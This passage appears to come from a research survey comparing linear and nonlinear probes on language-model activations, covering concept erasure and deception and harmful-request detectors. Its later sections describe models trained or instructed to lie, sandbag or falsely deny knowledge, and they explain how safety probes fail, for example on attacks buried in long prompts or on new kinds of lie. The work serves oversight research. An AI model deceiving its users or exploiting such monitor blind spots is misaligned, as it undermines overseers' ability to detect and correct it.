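The standard check on a flexible probe is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a task such as identifying parts of speech, they give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The difference

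selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

is large if the probe does well on the real task but memorises poorly. On parts of speech, linear probes had higher selectivity than MLPs of similar accuracy.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an MLP probe had to predict an object's colour from the activations of six language models. The right answer was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, but the same kind of probe scored 88% to 99% in a control with shuffled labels. Without the control, the researchers would have concluded that all six models encode the colour in a form the probe can decode. After the control was applied, the MLP was the only method that could decode the answer in just 5 of 72 combinations of model and task.

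However, low selectivity doesn't prove that the information is missing. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for two measures of sentence structure throughout training. The control labels depended only on the word's identity, which is easy to read linearly from the residual stream. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control task always gives a word like "love" the same label, even though the word can be a noun or a verb.

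A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might use and randomises the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation leads to success. Some positions succeed more often than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. For the controls, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.28 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

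The control probe should also have the same size and training budget as the real probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026) matched both and repeated the shuffling ten times. On a task about odd and even counts, the controls stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. In some of the paper's other models, an MLP probe did slightly worse than a linear one (52.5% against 56.0% in one layer), so extra flexibility doesn't guarantee a better score on new data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) argues that researchers should ask which families of nonlinear probe are justified. This question is the probing version of the non-linear representation dilemma.

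Accuracy on held-out data can also be misleading. In the discussion of Marks's post, readers asked why some probes scored well below the 50% expected from guessing. The dataset paired each statement about a city with its negation, and a random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set. If most of the training statements that mention India are true, most of those left for testing are false, so a probe that has learned "India means true" will do worse than chance. Keeping related examples on the same side of the split avoids this.

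A causal test is still necessary after these checks, and removing one direction is a weak one. *Refit the Probe* argues that such a removal can't show whether a model needs the information. A newly trained probe, or the model itself, may still be able to read it from other directions.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

Linear concept erasure removes all of this linear information at once. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual convex training losses, if and only if every class has the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a class is its score for that class's average activation, so if the average activations are equal, the average scores are too. Individual scores can still vary around that shared average, but with a convex loss this variation never lowers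 the average loss.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, the formula simplifies to

a′ = a − [w · (a − μ) / (w · δ)] δ

where μ is the average of all activations, δ is the difference between the two class averages, and w is δ multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix. The method reads the concept with the probe direction w and subtracts it along the steering direction δ. In the earlier example, a cat added (1, 0), happiness added (1, 1), and the right probe for cats was (1, −1). A happy cat is at (2, 1). Leaving μ aside, its cat score is 1, so the method subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1), which is happiness alone.

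A nonlinear probe can detect a concept even when the average activation is the same whether the concept is true or false. For example, the exclusive-or is true at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and false at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and each pair averages (½, ½). LEACE would leave these activations unchanged, but a probe with two ReLU neurons can compute the exclusive-or perfectly.

It's tempting to conclude that whatever survives linear erasure has a curved encoding. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show why this doesn't follow. They studied chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. For illustration, suppose three quarters of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and a quarter of those without. Let one coordinate of the erased activation be

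(1 if there is a tube) − (2 if the lung has collapsed)

The encoding is a sum of two features. The average score is −½ both with and without a tube, so a linear probe trained on all patients learns nothing about the tube. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score 1 higher, so a threshold separates them.

In tests on pairs of facial attributes, He and colleagues found that nonlinear information remained after LEACE in all four image models they tested. They also point out that LEACE's guarantee holds only for the data used to fit it, so a linear probe may still recover some of the erased information from new activations.

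### Nonlinear erasure in 119 settings

An eraser has to do more than equalise averages to remove information that nonlinear probes can find. One approach adds products and other functions of the coordinates, then erases linearly in the larger space. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that this protects only against linear probes in that larger space. The paper's method, Obliviator, repeatedly trains an encoder to reduce a general measure of statistical dependence between the activation and the unwanted concept.

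*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) proposes another method. It trains an MLP probe to recognise the concept and uses the probe's gradient to find the change to each activation that would hide the concept. It keeps only the part of this change that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary, and moves each activation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. It does this for 60 rounds, retraining the probe every eight. The full version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and removes the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most.

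Avitan and colleagues tested concept erasure in 119 settings. Of these, 39 pair one of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, with one of three concepts: sycophancy, the gender of the person in a biography, or the safety of a response. The other 80 use an image model and 40 facial attributes, each tested with two sets of attributes to preserve. In every setting, they trained a new MLP probe to recover the erased concept. The table gives the probe's average accuracy in the language models, in percent, when the erasure was allowed to lower accuracy for the preserved concept by at most five points.

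| Concept | Always guessing the larger class | After LEACE | After removing two more directions | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

The five-point limit applies only to MANCE++. A nonlinear probe can still find a lot after linear erasure, but removing two more directions eliminates nearly all of what remains about sycophancy. In this respect, sycophancy resembles the weekday circle, which lies in a plane. Gender and safety are harder to remove, so they are more likely to have a more complicated encoding.

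MANCE++ did little damage to other information by the study's own measure. For gender, where the preserved concept was the person's profession, it lowered accuracy on the preserved concept by an average of 1.4 points, and the drop was smaller for the other two. With a limit of one point, it left an average of 1.6 points of accuracy above the larger-class baseline and met the limit in 33 of the 39 settings. Under the same limit, adding MANCE to older methods reduced the remaining accuracy above the baseline from 19.1 to 1.5 points for LEACE and from 15.2 to 1.8 points for a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes its direction.

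Correlated attributes were harder to separate in the images. MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for only 19 of the 40 targets when the preserved attributes were the five most correlated with the target, such as lipstick and heavy make-up for "male", compared with 39 when they were the five least correlated.

### How complete the erasure is

An accuracy equal to the larger-class baseline can mean that the concept is gone or that the probe failed to learn it. The probe clearly failed for gender in Gemma-3-12B, where it scored 53.9% after LEACE, exactly the baseline, but 60.6% after two more directions were removed. Removing directions can't add information, so the probe must have missed something after LEACE. Many MANCE++ scores also equal the baseline to three decimal places. The final probe had 128 hidden neurons and 200 training steps, while the probe inside MANCE had 512 neurons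 and 800 steps, so a stronger final test would be easy to run.

Avitan and colleagues also used test scores to choose which round of each method to report, which favours methods with many rounds to choose from. The comparison with Obliviator is uncertain too, because one table shows it staying within the one-point limit in 13 language settings and another shows it doing so in all 39.

The study's main theoretical claim is that edits do less damage to other concepts if they stay on the manifold of natural activations. To test this, the researchers ran a version of MANCE++ without the restriction to natural directions. With a limit of three points, this version left 9.8 points of accuracy above the baseline and met the limit in only 30 of the 39 settings, while MANCE++ left none on average and met it in 37. But this version also dropped the limit on how far each activation may move, so some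 of the damage may come from overly long steps. Dropping only the restriction on direction would be a fairer test. Even then, a benefit from staying near natural activations wouldn't show that the concept follows a curve, since natural activations could also fill a flat subspace.

### What leftover information says about the model

Belrose and colleagues point out that a model can use a concept only if its activations contain information about it. Erasing the concept completely would therefore prevent later layers from using it, unless they could recover it from other token positions. But finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, because activations contain a great deal of information that the model never uses.

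An erasure study of an Othello-playing network could mislead researchers about how the network represents disc colour. The network's moves respond to changes along a linear direction for "mine" versus "yours", and nobody has shown that it uses colour at all. Black and white discs have similar average activations, because each colour is "mine" about half the time. Linear erasure of colour would therefore change little, and a nonlinear probe would still read colour almost perfectly. A researcher could easily mistake that result for evidence that the network has a nonlinear code for colour.

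A network may use a feature without needing it for every prediction. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. Changing the board in the activations still changed the late moves, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network may have more than one way to compute them.

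Avitan and colleagues measured erasure only with probes, so their results don't show whether the models use the information that LEACE leaves behind. One could test this by putting the activations back into the model after erasure. If a model is as sycophantic after LEACE as before, but less so after nonlinear erasure, it probably uses the remaining information, provided that random changes of the same size don't also reduce sycophancy.

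*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) comes closer to testing behaviour. It repeatedly trains a probe for a trait, removes the directions the probe found, and uses all the removed directions to steer Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Linear and MLP probes gave similar control over most traits, including refusal, which was comparatively hard to steer with either. The exception was making the model answer in Chinese, where the MLP's directions worked about 50% better. These results come from one layer and one set of maths problems, but they give no evidence that nonlinear probes find better directions for steering refusal.

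## Linear and nonlinear detectors of deception and harmful requests

If language models encoded harmful intent or deception nonlinearly, nonlinear probes should detect them better than linear ones. For harmful requests they do, but on average by about one percentage point. A bigger problem for deception probes is that both linear and quadratic probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on another. Linear probes trained on the right kind of lie usually work well.

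### Adding products to a linear probe

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend the linear probe with polynomial terms. They average the activations over all tokens of a prompt to get a vector z, and compute

score = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ, with k from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64

The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. Each further term sums the coordinates of z, weighted by uₖᵣ, raises the sum to the power k and multiplies the result by λₖᵣ. Squaring a weighted sum multiplies every pair of coordinates, so the terms with k = 2 capture pairwise interactions, and higher powers capture interactions of three or more coordinates. For two yes-or-no features x and y, the single squared term (x − y)² computes the exclusive-or from the previous section.

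An activation in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 numbers, so a separate weight for every pair would require 29 million weights, and a separate weight for every triple would require 155 billion. Sharing 64 directions per power keeps the whole probe to 1.4 million weights. The researchers call it a truncated polynomial classifier because a user can stop the sum early. They fit the linear probe first and freeze it, then do the same for the squared terms and each higher power. A monitor can then run the linear probe on every prompt and compute higher powers only when the result is uncertain. On Gemma, this often worked as well as the full polynomial and needed little more computation than the linear probe.

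Tests of the method used WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to get past safety measures. It has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. A random fifth of the training set is used for validation. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which are high only if a probe flags most harmful prompts and most of the prompts it flags are harmful.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | MLP, test | Polynomial, test |
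|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

On the test prompts, the polynomial scored 0.9 points higher than the linear probe on average, and the MLP 0.5 points higher. From validation to test, the linear probe's score fell by 10.6 points and the polynomial's by 11.1. The test prompts may be harder, but the change of dataset affected scores far more here than the type of probe did.

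The gains were much larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma, the polynomial's accuracy was almost ten percentage points higher for requests about individuals' private information and for requests involving social stereotypes and discrimination. But these figures come from layer 40, although the validation scores favoured layer 32. Across all prompts, the polynomial raised the F1 score at layer 40 from 86.86 to 88.50. Moving the linear probe to layer 32 achieves most of that gain, with a score of 88.03. Each category also contains only a fraction of the 1,700 test prompts, and in a category of 80, a ten-point difference would be eight prompts.

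A test on other datasets provides better evidence for the polynomial. ToxicChat has about 5,000 prompts, of which 7% are toxic. Without any training on ToxicChat, the polynomial caught 82.2% of the toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Because the polynomial did better on both measures, a different threshold alone can't explain the gap. Oldfield and colleagues attribute most of the remaining false alarms to different standards for what counts as harmful. For example, their nonlinear probes flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels harmless.

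Unlike an MLP, a polynomial also lets us calculate exactly how much each pair of coordinates adds to the score. For a request for instructions to build a nuclear bomb, the score up to the squared terms was 18.11, and the strongest pairs contributed 0.005 each. The interactions are spread so thinly over the coordinates that knowing them explains little. Oldfield and colleagues suggest computing the products from SAE features instead, which might help.

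### How a probe combines the tokens

A probe also has to combine its scores for many tokens into one decision, and how it does this can matter more than whether each score is computed linearly. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect cyberattack requests in short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then ran tests that included attacks buried in up to a million tokens of code. Suppose an attack takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, and a linear probe scores each attack token 10 and every other token −1. The average score is −0.99, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt without an attack.

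The table gives error rates in percent. The overall error is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which false alarms on ordinary requests count most because real attacks are rare.

| Detector | Overall error | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.18 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63 | 1.73 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
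| Attention probe | 3.53 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 3.28 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 2.38 | 1.34 | 29.34 | 4.92 |
| Attention probe with short windows | 2.64 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 2.04 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

The two linear probes have the same weights. The second keeps a running average of the token scores, in which each new score counts for half, and uses the highest value the average reaches. It missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts, so the linear scores contained the information needed to detect them, and averaging over the whole prompt had obscured it. But it also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

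The attention probe is nonlinear, since it passes each token's activation through a small MLP before averaging the outputs with learned weights. It still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. Training on long prompts fixed this but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues got nearly the same result when training on short prompts by averaging within windows of ten tokens and using the highest-scoring window.

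The attention probes use an MLP and also combine tokens differently from the linear probes, so we can't tell how much the MLP contributes. Testing a purely linear score with the same attention weights and windows could isolate its effect. No probe was best on every test set. The researchers conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable probe design and varied training data.

### Three reasons a deception probe can fail

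Deception is a harder case, since probes that work on one dataset often do badly on another. This failure has at least three possible explanations, each calling for a different remedy. They are easiest to compare in toy networks whose activation is two numbers, (x, y).

The model may encode deception nonlinearly, for example as an exclusive-or, with true answers at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and lies at (1, 0) and (0, 1). A quadratic probe can then separate lies from true answers, but a linear probe cannot, however much training data it has.

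"Deception" may also cover several concepts, each represented linearly. Suppose inventing a fact raises the activation coordinate x by 1, and concealing a fact raises the coordinate y by 1. A linear probe trained only on inventions will rely on x and miss concealments, but one trained on both can use x + y to detect both.

The third possibility is that the training data confound deception with something else. Suppose every lie raises x by 1, and role-play raises y by 3. In the training data, all the lies and none of the true answers come from role-play. The direction from the average true answer to the average lie is then (1, 3), and the midpoint between their scores is 5. A probe with that threshold flags honest role-play, which scores 9, and misses an ordinary lie, which scores 1. Adding honest role-play and ordinary lies to the training data would help, but a more flexible probe wouldn't,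 because it would have the same confound in its training data.

A probe's low score on a new kind of lie fits all three explanations. Training a new linear probe on those lies is more informative, because if it works, nonlinear encoding is unlikely to be why the original probe failed.

### Seven probes and four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared seven types of probe on four kinds of lie. They trained them on data that included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The tests came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark of lies that models produce themselves:

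- In the convincing game, the model follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
- In the gender secret, fine-tuning has taught the model the user's gender and told it to keep this secret, and it denies knowing it.
- In the harmful choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the context is dangerous, such as building a bioweapon.
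- In the knowledge denial, the model claims not to know how to do something hazardous although it does.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The first four rows use activations from two thirds of the way through the network, and the averages also include a layer one fifth of the way through. The quadratic probe is Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial without the terms above second order.

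| Kind of lie | Linear | Quadratic | Follow-up question | Follow-up question, matching data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Harmful choice | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Knowledge denial | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The linear average of 0.47 is close to chance because it combines a good score on the convincing game with a very bad one on knowledge denial. Reversing the probe's sign on knowledge denial would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87, so the probe's direction carries a good deal of linear information about the lies, but with the wrong sign. Moustafa and colleagues note that Liars' Bench reported a similarly low 0.12 with a different model. They call this anti-transfer and conclude that the model's representation of a fabrication is inverted when it falsely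 denies dangerous knowledge. The probe may instead have learned something like "this answer supplies information", which is more typical of lies in the training data but of honest answers on knowledge denial.

The quadratic probe was no better overall, but the comparison may be unfair. Oldfield and colleagues trained their polynomial on tens of thousands of prompts and warned that it would probably need stronger safeguards against overfitting with little data. The order was reversed in Gemma-2-27B, where the quadratic probe averaged 0.54 and the linear one 0.49. Nearly all of that difference comes from knowledge denial, and both averages are close to guessing.

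### What the matched probe leaves open

The last column of the table also comes from a linear probe. After the model's answer, the researchers added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and a prewritten reply, "No", and the probe read the activation at the final token. They trained a separate probe for each kind of lie on half of the examples and tested it on the other half.

The column beside it isolates the effect of the training data. Both columns use logistic regression on the activations after the follow-up question, but one probe was trained on the general training data and the other on examples of the lie being tested. Training on that specific lie raised the average AUROC from 0.41 to 0.93. Asking the question made little difference by itself, and the improvement didn't require a nonlinear probe. The main problem in Mistral therefore seems to be that probes trained on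 some lies don't generalize to others.

It is less clear whether the lie itself has a linear encoding. The model processes the follow-up question after giving its answer, and this could make information that was hard to read linearly easy to read. A probe trained on matching data can also exploit anything that distinguishes the lies in that dataset. In the gender secret, for example, every lie is a denial, so a probe could score well by recognising denials. Moustafa and colleagues rightly call this column optimistic.

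No quadratic probe was trained on matching data, so we don't know whether one would have done better than the matched linear probe. A quadratic probe would have had plenty of room to improve in Gemma-2-27B, where the matched linear probe averaged only 0.77 and scored 0.61 on the harmful choice. Such a low score could come from nonlinear encoding, mislabelled examples, or a model that doesn't represent its answer as a lie.

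Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the follow-up question isn't needed. They trained linear probes on 80% of each of ten deception datasets and tested them on the remaining 20%, without asking the model about its answer. The AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. These probes could also exploit the peculiarities of a dataset, but their scores leave almost no room for a nonlinear probe to do better on new examples from the same datasets.

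### Several linear concepts under one name

Natarajan and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of deception need different probes. They used a standard method in which the model receives the same factual statement twice, once with a system prompt asking it to be honest and once with one asking it to deceive. A linear probe is then trained on the model's activations to distinguish the two cases. The training data excludes the last five tokens of the statement, so that the probe has to rely on the instruction rather than on whether the statement is true.

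The contrast in a probe's training data mostly determines what the probe detects. One study used pairs of system prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and pairs that differed only in general wording. Among 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, the choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%.

The default pair had an average AUROC of 0.689 on the ten datasets. The best single replacement raised this by 0.032, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108, to 0.797. Part of the 0.108 gain is luck, because the researchers picked each winner from many probes after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe on one half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets for each kind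 of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and was among the top three in 8. Specialisation clearly helps, but less consistently than one would expect from the 0.108 gain.

The 16 probes also seem to detect fewer than 16 concepts. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and three other kinds of deception had an average correlation of 0.85, so these probes mostly detect the same thing. The 16 probes formed four groups, one of which contained only the probe for counterfeits.

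In one example, the model played a spokesperson instructed to protect Boeing's reputation and was asked whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. When the model answered truthfully, the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies classified it as honest. The researchers suggest that the default probe responds to a departure from what the role requires, while the overt-lie probe responds to whether the statement is false.

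Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained linear probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. The best probes were over 90% accurate. The researchers then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained a new probe, and repeated this until no probe beat guessing. This took about 20 rounds in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and DeepSeek 7B, though the directions removed may not all represent separate concepts.

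But the number of rounds can exceed the number of concepts. Suppose one concept raises both x and y by 1, and y is so noisy that the first probe uses only x. After we remove x, a second probe can still find the concept in y, so the method counts two directions for one concept. The erasure formula in the previous section could remove both traces with a single subtraction along (1, 1). A high count shows that the information is spread widely, but it doesn't show that deception is nonlinear, just as the cone of refusal directions didn't show that refusal is nonlinear. Boxo and colleagues also acknowledge that this may not be true deception, since the models were following an instruction to defend a given answer.

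Moustafa and colleagues found that training a probe on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together was not the best choice for any of their four tests, although we might expect such a mixture to do well if deception consists of several linear concepts. The mixture may have blurred the signal, or the tests may have contained kinds of lie that it lacked, in which case no combination of the three types would have been enough.

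### Training data that confound truth with the expected answer

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) created a case of confounding in which every variable is known. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then somebody asks for it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the truth and for lying to rivals. There are four cases:

| Who asks | True bit | Expected answer |
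|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we train a probe to read the true bit, using conversations with allies because the model is honest in them. The true bit and the expected answer are the same in all of these conversations, so the labels fit both equally well. If the probe learns the expected answer, it will be wrong in every conversation with a rival.

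This is almost exactly what happened in Gemma-2-9B. The trained model lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, the linear probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. The expected answer in those conversations is always the opposite bit, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. A linear probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the 0.006 doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

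The true bit is the exclusive-or of the expected answer and whether a rival is asking, so a linear probe can read it only if the activations also represent it separately. That representation could be copied from the bit in the system prompt. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe was no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the model must have computed the bit. However, none of the models in this version lied reliably.

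The experiment has other limits. The mixed probe had twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, which a developer who has not yet caught a model lying would not have. The model also may not use the bit that the probe reads. Adding the mixed probe's direction to Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

Another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, shows that a probe can score well on honest examples and still detect deception poorly. Jayabahu varied the wording of an instruction to deceive rivals and compared two linear probes, one trained under the same wording as the test and one under a different wording. Both classified every ally example in the test correctly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

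### Finding a linear probe that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, asked whether the training data alone could produce a linear probe that works on other kinds of deception. They trained probes on role-play in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in a test) and two kinds of deception from a scenario about insider trading. They used the 100 dimensions along which the role-play activations vary most. For the third column of the table, they used a search to select a few of these dimensions by how well they worked on labelled examples of the new deception, but learned the probe's weights only from role-play.

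| Deception | Trained on role-play | Role-play weights, chosen dimensions | Trained on the new deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

In the remaining test, where the model confirms or denies insider trading, the ordinary probe already had an AUROC of 0.874, and training on the new data raised it to 0.950.

The search needed only 8 to 15 dimensions on average. Keeping the same number of highest-variance dimensions did much worse on both tasks in the table. So did keeping the dimensions the original probe relied on most, which suggests that this probe had learned features of role-play that don't apply elsewhere. In the toy network with confounded data, this would correspond to discarding y and keeping x. The new probe's weights came from the same role-play examples, so the improvement on these tasks required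 neither a nonlinear probe nor fitting weights to the new deception.

A developer who needs to detect an unknown kind of deception has no labelled examples to guide the search. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model read the role-play texts at both extremes of each dimension and judge whether the contrast between them would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 highest-scoring dimensions. On the insider-trading report, this closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the label-guided search, raising the AUROC to 0.881. On sandbagging, it closed only 25% of the gap, reaching 0.662. The method is promising, but the evidence so far comes from one layer of one model and one training dataset.

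### How much evidence there is for nonlinear encoding

Confounded training data or a mixture of linear concepts would explain the results better than nonlinear encoding would. The first two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that a linear probe will fail on new kinds of lie and succeed after training on them. Training one linear probe on many kinds of lie, each paired with honest answers in the same setting, would help separate them. The probe should work on all kinds of lie, including those left out of training, if the problem is confounding, but should still fail on some of the left-out kinds if there are several concepts.

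None of these studies compared linear and nonlinear deception probes that both had plenty of matching data, so a modest nonlinear component could have gone unnoticed. This comparison would be most useful where matched linear probes are far from perfect, as they were for sandbagging in Llama and the harmful choice in Gemma.

A probe that scores better on familiar lies may not do better on new ones. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that in the worst case, when the pattern to be detected is as unpredictable as a cryptographic function, a more expressive probe can memorise its training examples and still do no better than guessing on new ones.
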